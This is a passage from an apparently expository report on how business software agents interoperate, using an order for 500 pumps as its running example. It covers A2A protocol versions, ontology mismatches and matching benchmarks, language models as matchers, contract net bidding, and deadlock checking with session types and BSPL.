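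During the ten days before delivery, the purchasing agent can ask for the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the sales agent posts them. The third method suits a long order best, but the sales agent only has to try to send each update at least once, and it may give up after repeated failures. The A2A Protocol specification also warns against relying on messages for critical information. The sales agent should put results such as a confirmed delivery date in an artifact, which is an output stored with the task.

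A2A does not fully prevent duplicate orders. The sales agent may use message identifiers to detect repeats but does not have to. If the connection drops, the purchasing agent can ask for a list of its recent tasks before it orders again. Version 1.0 introduced this function. Before that, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work.

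The specification also contradicts itself about how long the first request should take. Its description of the send operation requires the server to return immediately, but its description of the operation's settings requires the server to wait, by default, until the task has ended or needs input from the client. For the pumps, the difference could be ten days. Ghumare follows the second rule and considers it the most likely cause when calls to an agent time out. The purchasing agent can avoid the problem by asking for an immediate reply. As with the larger ambiguity reported for the CORBA Event Service, developers at two firms could each follow the text and build agents that do not work together.

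### Mixing old and new versions

Version 1.0 of A2A changed much of what agents sent under version 0.3. The agent's card had a single address field in 0.3, but in 1.0 it lists interfaces, each with its own address, binding and protocol version. Version 1.0 also renamed the operations, changed the state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" and removed the field that identified a piece of content as text, file or data.

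An A2A client states its protocol version with each request, and the server assumes 0.3 if the client states none. A server that doesn't support that version must return a specific error. A server can support more than one version by listing an interface for each on its card.

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a practical test of all six pairings of two clients with three servers.

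| | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, compatibility off | 1.0 server, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 client | Works | Fails | Works |
| 1.0 client | Works | Works | Works |

The one failure occurred before the client sent any message. The old client fetched the new card, did not find the address where it expected it, and stopped before the server could report that the versions differed. The specification recommends that agents ignore fields they do not recognise, which helps when a new version adds a field but not when it moves one that old clients need.

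In the pump order, the manufacturer can therefore upgrade first without losing contact with the supplier. If the supplier upgrades first and leaves the compatibility setting off, its default in the software tested, the manufacturer's next order will fail even though neither firm has changed its prices, products or policies. To prevent this, the supplier has to change both its card and its server's settings. A customer's platform may also hold an old copy of the card. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* gives the example of Gemini Enterprise, Google's agent platform for companies, where someone has to update the stored copy after such a change.

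The test used one trivial agent that always returned the same greeting, and the published code is all in Python, so it shows that the compatibility layer can work but not that it handles long tasks or software in other languages. The toolkits for different languages developed at different speeds. The JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification. According to announcements from Quarkus, a Java software project, an early 1.0 release of the Java toolkit deliberately dropped compatibility with 0.3, and a later release restored it. Vectara handles mixed versions differently. Its *A2A Protocol* documentation says the company publishes its 1.0 card at a path of its own, so a client that checks only the standard path will not find that card.

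Conformance tests can catch some of these problems. The protocol's developers, who publish their code as a2aproject, maintain a kit that tests whether agents can exchange messages, stream updates, deliver notifications, and resume and cancel a task after a disconnection, and a separate suite that checks a server against the specification. Passing is good evidence that the software handles the tested operations correctly, but little evidence that two firms use the same fields in an order. A supplier can also install software that passes every test and then lock out its older customers with one setting.

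A live agent that claims to support A2A may not follow the specification. The description of UltraSkye's *a2a-compliance*, an independent checking tool, cites a report by A2A's maintainers that compliance among real-world endpoints was "near zero". The figure is second-hand and comes from a developer whose tool addresses the problem, so it is weak evidence of how many agents fail. It is still a reason for the manufacturer to test a supplier's live agent before depending on it.

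### MCP, and who uses and governs A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. An MCP server lists its tools, with a description and an input schema for each, and the agent calls a tool and gets a result. In the pump example, the sales agent could use MCP to look up stock in the supplier's own database, while the purchasing agent would use A2A to place the order. The choice between the protocols is partly a matter of design, because the supplier could also offer "place order" as an MCP tool. A2A fits better when the other side may ask questions, take days or refuse, because A2A tasks have states for all of these.

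Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and a competing protocol from IBM merged into A2A that August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced A2A's move on 17 August 2026 and presented it as protection against control by any single vendor. A2A was already under the Linux Foundation, which limits how much the move changes. The A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the project's status in the new foundation as "Growth Stage".

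More than 150 organisations support A2A, up from about 50 at its launch, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. The figure does not measure how many working connections exist between firms. The most detailed example of production use in the Agentic AI Foundation announcement is Huawei's phone assistant, which uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants to let users start messages and calls through them. The announcement also reports production use in supply chains but does not name a firm that orders goods this way. The closest named case is a Google Cloud and PayPal project in which shopping and merchant agents communicate over A2A and a companion protocol authorises the payment.

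A2A also has competitors, particularly for discovery. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other agent protocols, including Agentic Resource Discovery, which authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in the summer of 2026. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called the situation a "land grab". Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services are easy to find. Large vendors therefore have a reason to promote their own schemes, and it matters to a small pump supplier which scheme its customers use.

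## How do agents come to mean the same thing by the same message?

A2A can carry the order for 500 pumps to the sales agent in a form the agent can parse, but the two firms still have to agree on what the fields mean. Otherwise, the manufacturer can get the wrong pumps even if every field arrives intact.

### Names, units, scope and identifiers

The simplest mismatch is between names. The manufacturer's order may specify a cast-iron "casing" while the supplier's catalogue lists the same part as a "housing". One name can also stand for two things. Malucelli, Rocha and Oliveira (2004), in *B2B Transactions Enhanced with Ontology-Based Services*, give an example of each from the car trade. A buyer's agent that wants a "tyre" gets no offer from a firm that sells "tires", so it loses a deal it could have made. An agent that wants a road "wheel" may start negotiating with a firm that sells steering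 wheels, and waste time or buy the wrong thing.

An agent can misread a number sent without its unit. Suppose the manufacturer needs pumps that move 400 litres a minute, but the sales agent reads the figure as US gallons. The sales agent will offer pumps that move about 1,500 litres a minute. Once somebody notices the difference, a fixed formula can convert one unit to the other. Converting currencies also requires an exchange rate and an agreement on which day's rate to use.

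Differences of scope are harder to resolve. Both firms may use the word "pump", but the manufacturer means a pump with its electric motor, while the supplier sells motors separately. No formula converts one concept into the other, and the manufacturer may not notice the difference until 500 pumps arrive without motors.

The firms can also agree on every concept and still fail to identify a particular product. The manufacturer's part P-100 may be the supplier's part 77-2031, and the agents can't work that out from the concept of a pump. They need a lookup table, a shared numbering scheme or a pointer to the thing itself. Beneduce, Gallo and colleagues propose pointers in *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Semantic Interoperability for Logistic Applications*. In their example, Bob asks a shopkeeper for "a mouse" and means the model the shopkeeper sold to Maria the day before. If the message links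 the word to a page that describes that mouse, the shopkeeper learns both that Bob wants a computer device and which one he wants.

Finally, firms may describe the same product by different attributes. In an example from Malucelli and colleagues, a buyer's agent specifies a car engine by eight attributes and the seller's agent describes the one it offers by six. Only power, quantity and delivery time appear on both lists. The buyer considers torque essential, so the agents can't sensibly discuss price until the seller states the engine's torque.

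### Is an "industrial pump" a "pump"?

An ontology records distinctions like these in a form that software can reason with. Many ontologies use a description logic, a restricted kind of logic for defining concepts in terms of one another. The manufacturer's ontology might contain this definition:

Pump ≡ Device ⊓ ∃moves.Fluid

The sign ≡ means "is exactly", ⊓ means "and", and ∃moves.Fluid stands for everything that moves at least one fluid. A pump is therefore exactly a device that moves some fluid. The supplier has a narrower concept:

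IndustrialPump ≡ Machine ⊓ ∃moves.Liquid ⊓ ∃usedIn.Factory

One concept subsumes another if everything that falls under the second must also fall under the first. The manufacturer's agent has to determine whether "pump" subsumes "industrial pump", written IndustrialPump ⊑ Pump. The firms' definitions alone can't settle this, because they use different words. Suppose the firms also have two bridging statements, Machine ⊑ Device and Liquid ⊑ Fluid, and mean the same thing by "moves". A reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from such statements, then tries to construct a counterexample.

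1. It assumes that some object x is an industrial pump but not a pump.
2. By the supplier's definition, x is a machine and moves something, y, that is a liquid.
3. By the bridging statements, x is a device and y is a fluid.
4. So x is a device that moves a fluid, which makes it a pump and contradicts the assumption.

No counterexample can exist, so every industrial pump is a pump, and the supplier's goods qualify for an order that asks for pumps. But the reasoner can find a pump that isn't an industrial pump. A bicycle pump is a device that moves air, and the definitions don't require it to move a liquid or be in a factory. A firm that asks for industrial pumps therefore can't accept everything that another firm calls a pump.

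Reasoners can also expose bad bridging statements. Suppose the supplier classes a "pump kit" as a spare part, no pump is a spare part in the manufacturer's ontology, and somebody maps "pump kit" to "pump". A pump kit would then have to both be and not be a spare part, so none could exist. Logicians call such a set of statements incoherent, though it may still be consistent (free of outright contradiction) as long as nobody lists an actual pump kit.

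The reasoner uses only the definitions and bridges that people have written down, so the quality of its results depends on them. If the statement Liquid ⊑ Fluid is missing, it can't show that industrial pumps are pumps. If neither definition mentions motors, it will match the two firms' pumps even though one kind comes without a motor.

### One shared vocabulary or 190 mappings

One way to bridge the firms' vocabularies is to agree on a common one, a shared ontology. Each firm can adopt it internally or keep its own terms and map them to the shared ones. Without it, each pair of firms needs its own mapping, much as each pair of design programs needed translators, except that one mapping can serve both directions. Among n firms there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 firms need 190 pairwise mappings, but only 20 mappings to a shared ontology. Adding another firm takes 20 new mappings in the pairwise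 scheme and one in the shared scheme.

A shared ontology saves fewer mappings when firms trade with only some of the others, as most do. If each of the 20 firms trades with three partners, 30 pairwise mappings are enough. A pairwise mapping can also be more exact, since it doesn't have to pass through a third party's concepts. Translating through a shared ontology takes two mappings, and either may be wrong. If each firm has mapped a given term correctly with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, both mappings are correct with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

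The shared ontology also needs a trusted central body to keep it up to date, according to Beneduce and colleagues, who count acceptance, construction and expressiveness among the other difficulties. Industry has produced several product classifications, including eClass, ETIM, UNSPSC and GPC, so a pump maker may still need mappings between them.

Shared ontologies were central to the semantic web, a plan from around 2000 for web data that software agents could act on. In its best-known scenario, two siblings have their agents arrange physiotherapy for their mother by consulting the agents of her doctor, her insurer and the clinics. Kirrane (2021), in *Intelligent Software Web Agents*, concluded that the plan had yet to be realised, although its technologies had proved effective for representing knowledge and integrating data.

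### Settling meanings during the exchange

Agents that meet for the first time may have neither a shared ontology nor a mapping between their own ontologies. Laera, Blacoe and colleagues (2007) argue in *Argumentation over Ontology Correspondences in MAS* (multi-agent systems) that in an open system, where agents come and go, agents can agree on terms only through some form of negotiation. They negotiate over correspondences, proposed links between a term in one ontology and a term in the other.

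In argumentation, agents negotiate by exchanging reasons. Trevor Bench-Capon, one of Laera's co-authors, had developed a form called value-based argumentation, in which every argument promotes some value and agents may rank the values differently. An attack fails for an agent that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's.

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes that "casing" corresponds to "housing" because a dictionary lists them as synonyms. The sales agent objects that in its ontology a housing is part of a motor, while the manufacturer's casing is part of a pump. The arguments conflict, since the first relies on names and the second on structure. If both agents trust structure more, they drop the correspondence, and if both trust names more, they accept it. If they differ, they reach no agreement and can leave the term out or ask a person. Argumentation doesn't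 guarantee a correct mapping, but it shows where the agents disagree because they trust different kinds of evidence.

A firm may not want to show a partner its whole ontology, which can reveal what the firm makes and how. In *Negotiating over Ontological Correspondences with Asymmetric and Incomplete Knowledge*, Payne and Tamma assume that agents know different things about how their terms correspond. In a related design, they give each agent a private and incomplete set of correspondences, some of which link one term to several others. The agents hold a dialogue to choose among the correspondences both find acceptable, until no term has two meanings. Each agent can keep part of its ontology confidential.

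Correspondences that agents have agreed on can still contradict each other, as with the pump kit. One experiment tested a dialogue in which agents could reject a correspondence that caused a contradiction, or weaken it, for instance by replacing "is exactly" with "is a kind of". Fewer contradictions remained at the end, and the resulting alignments (sets of correspondences) were no less effective.

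Agents can also explain a term by examples. In *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (2023), one agent keeps giving examples of a property until the other understands it. A sales agent might explain "self-priming" by listing some pumps in its catalogue that are self-priming and some that aren't. The paper also proposes judging this understanding by how well the agents then perform a joint task, which is closer to what a firm cares about than agreement with an expert's list.

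All these methods except explanation by example require a common language for talking about terms. The method in *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) needs no such language. Its agents share only the rules about which message may follow which in a task, and they learn each other's words by trying to complete the task.

In their example, an English-speaking customer orders drinks from an Italian waiter. The customer knows seven expressions, among them "to drink", "beer", "size" and "pint". When it first hears an Italian word, it gives each of the seven possible readings a weight of 1/7. Under both sides' rules, the waiter must ask exactly once what the customer wants to drink, and must ask about size after an order for beer. Suppose the customer has understood the first question and ordered a beer, and the waiter replies "tipo". The customer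 can rule out "to drink", because the waiter has already asked that question. It shifts weight to readings that the rules still allow, such as "size", and acts on the most likely one. If the rules allow no reading of a later message, the interaction fails and the customer stops.

A failure doesn't show which word the customer misread. The customer may have read the last message correctly and an earlier one incorrectly, so the method adjusts the weights of possible readings gradually and doesn't delete any. It can start with no alignment or with an existing one that needs repair, and one agent can use it without the other's cooperation. Chocron and Schorlemmer tested two versions, one of which also uses the logical content of each rule to improve learning. Given enough interactions, the agents converge on an alignment that also works for tasks they haven't yet encountered.

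The assumptions limit how far this applies to firms. No message may get lost, and each word must have exactly one counterpart in the other vocabulary, which rules out differences of scope such as the missing motor. The two sides' rules must also match. In the first version of the drinks example, the customer may order both wine and beer but the waiter accepts only one drink, and translating the words correctly doesn't fix that. Learning from failed interactions is also expensive if each one is a real order for 500 pumps, so a firm would probably want its agent to practise on test orders.

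### ForEV and short-lived ontologies

ForEV, a platform from the University of Porto, was an attempt to bring such help into trade between firms. It helps a customer assemble a virtual enterprise, with car assembly as its example domain. A market agent represents the customer, enterprise agents represent the firms, and a register agent introduces them to each other. At first, all the agents had to use one ontology that the register agent maintained.

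Malucelli and colleagues proposed letting each firm keep its own ontology and adding an "ontology-based services agent". The agent follows all negotiations and steps in when it detects a misunderstanding, even if nobody has asked. It can translate a term, convert units or currencies, and point out that an offer lacks a mandatory attribute. If it doesn't recognise a term, it asks the agents involved or looks it up through a web service, then adds what it learns to its own ontology for later rounds.

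The design is attractive because nobody has to map two complete ontologies in advance. If the order for pumps uses only a dozen terms, the services agent has to deal with only those. However, Malucelli and colleagues report no measurements, so how often it would detect a misunderstanding is unknown. Detection is the hard part, because two agents that mean different things by "wheel" exchange normal messages. The design is also in tension with another of ForEV's aims, letting firms keep their market strategies private, because an agent that monitors every negotiation sees every competitor's offers.

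*HLA Multi Agent/Short-Lived Ontology Platform for Enterprise Interoperability*, by Zacharewicz, Labarthe and colleagues, describes a platform with no such central helper. The platform follows the federated approach and builds on the High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard that the US Department of Defense introduced to connect separate simulations. A sender can supply the ontology needed to interpret its data, and the ontology can expire after use.

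Zacharewicz and colleagues distinguish two ways for agents to interpret a message the same way. The sender can transmit the ontology together with the data, which makes messages larger and lets an eavesdropper interpret what it intercepts. Or it can send only the data, and the receiver requests the ontology if its own isn't enough. They chose the second way for its confidentiality, although it may take more messages. On the receiving side, one agent stores the incoming data, another checks them against the local ontology, and a third contacts the sender if something is missing.

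For the pump order, the supplier would receive "delivery: 10 days", find that its ontology has no entry for the manufacturer's delivery term, and ask for a definition. The reply might define the term as a number of calendar days. This works if the supplier already has the concept of a calendar day. If the definition uses other unknown terms, the supplier has to ask about those too, so the two firms still need some shared concepts. The supplier also has to recognise that a term is foreign. If both ontologies contain "delivery time", but one means working days and the other calendar days, the supplier won't ask. Zacharewicz and colleagues present a design but no test of it.

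### How software finds and scores correspondences

Writing correspondences by hand is slow for large ontologies, so researchers have built programs, called matchers, that propose them. A matcher typically starts by comparing names, allowing for synonyms and differences in spelling. It then compares structure, since two concepts with similar neighbours are more likely to correspond. Some matchers also use a reasoner to remove proposals that would make a concept impossible. *CRASM-Gate* (2026), a paper on mapping between industrial standards, notes that a single measure of similarity rarely produces good mappings.

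Evaluators score a matcher by comparing its proposals with a reference list, usually made by experts. Precision (P) is the share of the proposals that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the reference list that the matcher found. Suppose the list contains 100 correspondences and a matcher proposes 80, of which 72 are correct. Its precision is 72/80 = 0.90 and its recall is 72/100 = 0.72. The F-measure combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.80 here.

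The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers every year for two decades. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems in 12 tracks. Three of the tracks show how much scores depend on the ontologies being matched. "Anatomy" pairs an ontology of human anatomy with one of mouse anatomy. "Conference" pairs seven small ontologies about organising conferences. "Circular economy", the closest of the three to manufacturing, matches an ontology of product reuse and recycling with ontologies of materials and of products made from biological resources.

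| Matcher | Anatomy | Conference | Circular economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Agent-OM | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| ALIN | 0.91 | 0.65 | Did not enter |
| LogMap | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Identical names only | 0.77 | 0.53 | No score |

The figures are F-measures. In the anatomy track, a program that matches only identical names scores 0.77, so much of the best systems' score comes from easy cases. In the circular economy track, LogMap found 91% of the reference correspondences, but half of the matches it proposed were wrong. All four matchers in that track wrongly matched names that only shared a word.

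The F-measure can also favour the wrong matcher for a firm's purposes. ALIN won the conference track with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.68, ahead of LogMap with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.56. A firm might well prefer LogMap, because a missing correspondence usually leads to a question, while a wrong one can lead to a wrong delivery. A variant of the F-measure that gives more weight to precision ranks LogMap first, with 0.71 against 0.63 for ALIN.

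The results that matter most for a pump order come from a new track called "beyond equivalence". It includes pairs of real product classifications, and matchers must recognise broader, narrower and overlapping categories as well as identical ones. For eClass and UNSPSC, the reference list has 329 exact equivalents and more than 55,000 overlaps. The best matcher, MDMapper, found about 0.1% of the listed relations. For ETIM and eClass, which have far more exact equivalents, 97% of the relations MDMapper proposed were correct, but they covered only 29% of the list.

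The scores are low partly because the scoring gives no credit for a related category of the wrong type. A more lenient measure, which credits partly correct relations, raised MDMapper's average over the five product pairs only from 9% to 13%. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* attributes the results to the fact that most systems, with the exception of MDMapper, have limited support for relations other than equivalence. The differences of scope that could leave the manufacturer without motors are therefore the kind these programs handle worst.

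Terms are also difficult to match when their definitions combine several concepts. A supplier's "self-priming pump" might correspond to the manufacturer's "pump" together with a certain value for "priming method", rather than to any single term. When the OAEI tested Matcha on such combinations in the conference domain, none of the ones Matcha proposed were correct.

### Language models as matchers and referees

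Large language models can recognise that "casing" and "housing" are related without a hand-made list of synonyms, but using them to compare every pair of concepts takes too much computation to be practical. The two anatomy ontologies have 2,744 and 3,304 concepts, or about nine million pairs. Designers therefore tend to use a method that needs less computation to pick candidates, and the language model to make the final choice.

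*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes an ontology matcher built around language models and entered in two versions, one with commercial models and one with open-source models. Agent-OM came second on anatomy and had the best average on archaeological vocabularies in several languages, although that average was only 0.33. In the biomedical track, its F-measure ranged from 0.75 on one pair of disease ontologies to 0.21 on terms for tumours, where the best system reached 0.78.

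A more cautious design uses the language model only for doubtful cases. Lushnei (2026) reports that this approach ranked among the top two overall in the biomedical track. On the anatomy test, adding a language model more than halved LogMap's errors. The precision and recall that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues give imply that plain LogMap proposed about 1,286 correct correspondences and 116 wrong ones, while LogMapLLM, the version with a language model, proposed about 1,276 correct and 48 wrong. LogMapLLM took 500 seconds, compared with eight for LogMap. The anatomy test has been in use since 2007, so some of the answers may have been in the model's training data.

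A language model is less useful for judging whether terms match if it fails on the same cases as simpler methods. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) tested this on ontologies for defence data, using correspondences checked by a reasoner as the answer key. For each of 12 concepts, a model had to choose the best counterpart from a list or answer that there was none. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, got six right, and a version with additional training on one of the ontologies got seven. Both were right where comparing names would also have worked, and wrong where the two standards differ in substance. Twelve questions and one small model can't establish a general limit, and much stronger models exist. But the pattern is a reason to test a model on the difficult terms separately, because an average over all terms would hide the failures.

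The OAEI's interactive track gives some idea of how reliable a referee has to be. A simulated user answers a matcher's questions about doubtful correspondences and gives wrong answers at a set rate. On the conference ontologies, the F-measure of the matcher ALIN was as follows.

| Adviser | F-measure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Always right | 0.79 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.71 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.64 |
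| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.57 |

ALIN does worse with an adviser that errs a fifth of the time than with no adviser. LogMap asked fewer than half as many questions as ALIN and lost much less accuracy, with its score falling from 0.69 without help to 0.68 with the least reliable adviser. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the simulated errors were random and a language model's errors probably cluster on the hardest terms.

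*CRASM-Gate* accordingly applies fixed rules first and uses a language model selectively. A rule can establish with certainty that a pressure field must not receive a temperature, so that check doesn't need a model. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues see a plateau in the performance of existing strategies on the long-standing tracks. The language models in those entries date from 2025 or earlier, and neither Agent-OM nor LogMapLLM was among the five matchers evaluated on the product classifications. It is therefore not known how well the strongest current models would relate eClass to UNSPSC. OAEI (2026) lists the beyond-equivalence track again for the 2026 campaign, along with a new track for defence and security ontologies.

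### Ten terms in one order

Even a good average accuracy can be too low for business, because every term in an order must be right. Suppose an order has ten terms, each mapped correctly with an independent probability of 0.9. The whole order is then right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 0.96 per term, roughly Agent-OM's precision on anatomy, this rises to 66%. For the order to be right 95% of the time, each term would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

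The 35% is better read as the chance that a new pair of partners can trade correctly without anyone checking the mapping than as the share of their orders that will succeed, because a mapping error recurs in every order that uses the term. If the agents have mapped all ten terms correctly, they will understand every order of this type. If they have confused litres with gallons, every order that states a flow rate will be wrong.

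The small number of terms also makes checking practical. The two anatomy ontologies have thousands of concepts, but a pump order may use only ten terms, and a buyer and a seller can check ten proposed correspondences in an afternoon. They need to repeat the check only when one of them changes its terms. If partners change while the system is running, as Ruokolainen and Kutvonen expect, even an afternoon may be too long.

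As a simpler safeguard, the sales agent can restate the order in concrete terms before either side is bound. "Delivery by Thursday the 11th, 500 pumps, motors not included" would expose two of the misunderstandings described so far, whichever vocabulary the firms use. This works only if the sales agent mentions the motors and the purchasing agent, or a person at the manufacturer, compares the restatement with what the factory needs.

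## How do agents agree on which message may follow which?

Suppose the two firms have checked all ten terms in the order for 500 pumps, so their agents interpret "payment" and "delivery" the same way. The purchasing agent sends the order and the sales agent accepts it. The sales agent then waits for payment before shipping, while the purchasing agent waits for delivery before paying. The transaction stalls, although neither agent has misread a message.

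This is a deadlock, in which each party waits for something that only the other can provide. If the firms' programmers assumed different sequences but either firm would have been willing to go first, the firms can fix the deadlock by agreeing on an interaction protocol, a set of rules on who may send which message and when. If each firm has a policy against going first, perhaps because it doesn't trust a new partner, one of them must also change its policy.

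### Is message order part of meaning?

The Helsinki group counts the sequence of messages as semantic, so in its scheme the first kind of deadlock is a semantic failure. But when Ruokolainen and Kutvonen describe the interface of a single service, they list behaviour separately from syntax and semantics. They ask whether one service could replace another when they consider syntax and semantics, but they ask whether two services are compatible only when they consider behaviour.

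Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, place message order at a separate "operational" level, between the encoding of information and its meaning. They require that an agent be able to tell whether it may send a message using only the messages it has already sent and received. The business meaning is a further layer, in which an acceptance might, for instance, create a commitment to pay.

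The deadlock is a good argument for the separate level. The agents would still be stuck if the firms replaced "payment" and "delivery" with X and Y, so software can find the fault without an ontology. The Helsinki view is also reasonable, since the meaning of "accepted" depends on the offer before it. But a separate level is more useful to an engineer looking for the fault, because checking the order of messages requires quite different methods from matching terms.

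### The contract net with three bidders

The contract net is a well-known interaction protocol for an earlier step, choosing who gets the job. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers that divide a problem among themselves. In Smith's simulated example, processors need data from sensors to build a map of vehicle traffic. A processor announces the task, sensors in its area bid, and the processor awards contracts to a set of sensors that covers the area. Each sensor also chooses which announcement to answer and prefers the nearest processor, so the selection is mutual.

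FIPA adapted the protocol in a 2002 standard that added explicit messages for rejecting and confirming. Under that standard, the pump order could go as follows.

1. **Call.** The purchasing agent asks four suppliers for proposals to deliver 500 pumps within 10 calendar days. They have to reply by noon on Tuesday.
2. **Bids.** Three suppliers send proposals with a price and a delivery time. The fourth refuses because it has no stock.
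3. **Award.** After the deadline, the purchasing agent compares the proposals, accepts one and rejects the other two.
4. **Result.** The winner reports that it has done the work, or that it has failed.

Suppose each day without the pumps costs the manufacturer $1,500. Its agent adds this cost to the price.

| Bidder | Price per pump | Price of 500 | Delivery | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
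| A | $410 | $205,000 | 10 days | $15,000 | $220,000 |
| B | $420 | $210,000 | 5 days | $7,500 | $217,500 |
| C | $432 | $216,000 | 3 days | $4,500 | $220,500 |

B wins, although A has the lowest price. The protocol doesn't prescribe this calculation, and the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal it. Another buyer could use the same messages and take the cheapest bid.

Without the deadline, the purchasing agent could wait indefinitely for a supplier that never replies. But the deadline also means that a bid arriving at five past twelve loses automatically, even if it is the best. In Smith's version, by contrast, a manager could award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid came in, and the worst effect of a late bid was a less than ideal choice.

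Smith's computers cooperated on one problem, but suppliers have their own interests, so the FIPA standard makes a proposal binding on the bidder. Once the purchasing agent accepts B's proposal, B must deliver 500 pumps to the manufacturer in five days.

However, the exchange ends with B's report and has no step for payment. B could win the contract and then wait for its $210,000 while the manufacturer waits for its pumps. FIPA warned that real uses would almost certainly have to elaborate the pattern. A2A's task states don't set the order of payment and delivery either, because they only track a task's progress.

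### Checking an exchange with session types

Session types are a way to detect such a deadlock before anyone places an order. Kohei Honda and other computer scientists began developing them in the 1990s. A session type lists the messages one party may send and receive, and their sequence. In the usual notation, "!" means "send" and "?" means "receive", so "!Order" means "send an order".

Two parties are compatible if their types are dual, meaning that whenever one sends a message, the other is ready to receive it. To find the dual of a type, software replaces every "!" with "?" and vice versa, keeping the steps in the same order. It can then compare the result with the partner's actual type.

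| Step | Purchasing agent | Dual of the purchasing agent's type | Sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | !Order | ?Order | ?Order |
| 2 | ?Delivery | !Delivery | ?Payment |
| 3 | !Payment | ?Payment | !Delivery |

The last two columns match in step 1 but not in step 2, where both agents are waiting to receive. The check therefore fails because the types aren't dual.

The firms could fix this by agreeing that the supplier ships first, but that puts all the risk on the supplier. A deposit divides the risk between them. With a 40% deposit, which both firms' policies allowed in the earlier example, the manufacturer pays $84,000 of B's price before delivery and $126,000 after.

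Purchasing agent: !Order, !Deposit, ?Delivery, !Balance

Sales agent: ?Order, ?Deposit, !Delivery, ?Balance

Each step in one line is now the opposite of the corresponding step in the other, so the types are dual. If both agents follow their types, neither will wait for a message that the other isn't due to send. The supplier may still ship late or not at all, because a type describes which step comes next but doesn't enforce it.

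Types can also include choices. If the purchasing agent may accept or reject an offer, it has an internal choice, meaning that it decides. The sales agent then has an external choice and must be ready for either answer. If the sales agent's programmers forgot about rejections, its type has no branch for them and the check fails.

Checking each pair of firms separately can miss a deadlock among three. In the earlier deadlock over the pallets, the supplier, the manufacturer and the carrier were each waiting for one of the others. Each pair exchanges a single message, which one firm sends and the other receives, so all three pairs are dual even though the deadlock keeps the pumps from moving.

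Multiparty session types start from a description of the whole exchange. In Scribble, a language based on these types, a designer writes one global protocol, and software derives each party's part from it. The designer has to put some message first, so the protocol can't contain a circle of firms each waiting for the next to send a message. The Helsinki group's Pilarcos project also used session types to compare services.

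### When either order would do

Many firms don't care whether payment or delivery comes first, and some would be happy for the payment and the goods to be in transit at the same time. This flexibility is hard to express in Scribble. Chopra and colleagues tried letting the buyer choose whether to pay before or after receiving the goods.

Scribble's software rejected the protocol. If the purchasing agent chooses to receive the goods first, it sends nothing and waits. The sales agent cannot learn of that choice, so it may keep waiting for payment. The designer could add a message such as "please ship first", but payment and delivery still could not cross in transit. Chopra and colleagues found the same problem in two other languages. A fourth language could express both sequences but not messages that cross, because its messages are sent and received at the same moment.

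They also developed the language that did best in the comparison, and they chose the test cases. But this test case is an ordinary business situation, and they checked their Scribble examples with Scribble's own tools, so this particular result is credible. They suspect that the operator for parallel activity in some research versions of Scribble would run into the same difficulty, but they didn't test it.

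### BSPL

*Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) introduced the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). For each message, a BSPL protocol specifies which pieces of information the sender must already know and which ones the message creates. The order of messages follows from these requirements rather than from a list of steps.

A BSPL protocol for the pumps needs three messages.

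| Message | Sender | Must already know ("in") | Creates ("out") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchasing agent | Nothing | Order number, item |
| Delivery | Sales agent | Order number, item | Shipped |
| Payment | Purchasing agent | Order number, item | Paid |

"Knowing" has a narrow technical sense here. An agent knows a piece of information if a message that it has sent or received contains it. Let K be the set of everything an agent knows about one order, and let I and O be the "in" and "out" information of a message. A third label, "nil", marks information that the sender must not know and that the message doesn't create. Call that set N. In the formal rules that *Langshaw* (2026) sets out, the agent may send the message if

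I ⊆ K and K ∩ (O ∪ N) = ∅

To send a message, an agent must know all of I and nothing in O or N. Sending the message adds O to what the sender knows. The receiver may receive messages at any time, and adds both I and O to what it knows.

At the start, only the purchasing agent can act, because "delivery" and "payment" both need an order number. Once the sales agent receives the order, it knows the number and the item and may ship. The purchasing agent has known both since it sent the order, so it may pay before or after delivery.

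A designer would reproduce the deadlock by also requiring the sales agent to know "paid" before delivery and the purchasing agent to know "shipped" before payment. After the order, both agents know only the order number and the item, so neither may send anything. Removing one of the two requirements gives a fixed sequence, and removing both restores the flexible version.

Software can do this check. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, ran their checker on essentially the same protocol as the one in the table. Its three messages can be sent and received in 12 different orders. The checker classed all 12 as equivalent for its purposes, examined one, and confirmed in about a millisecond that the exchange can always finish.

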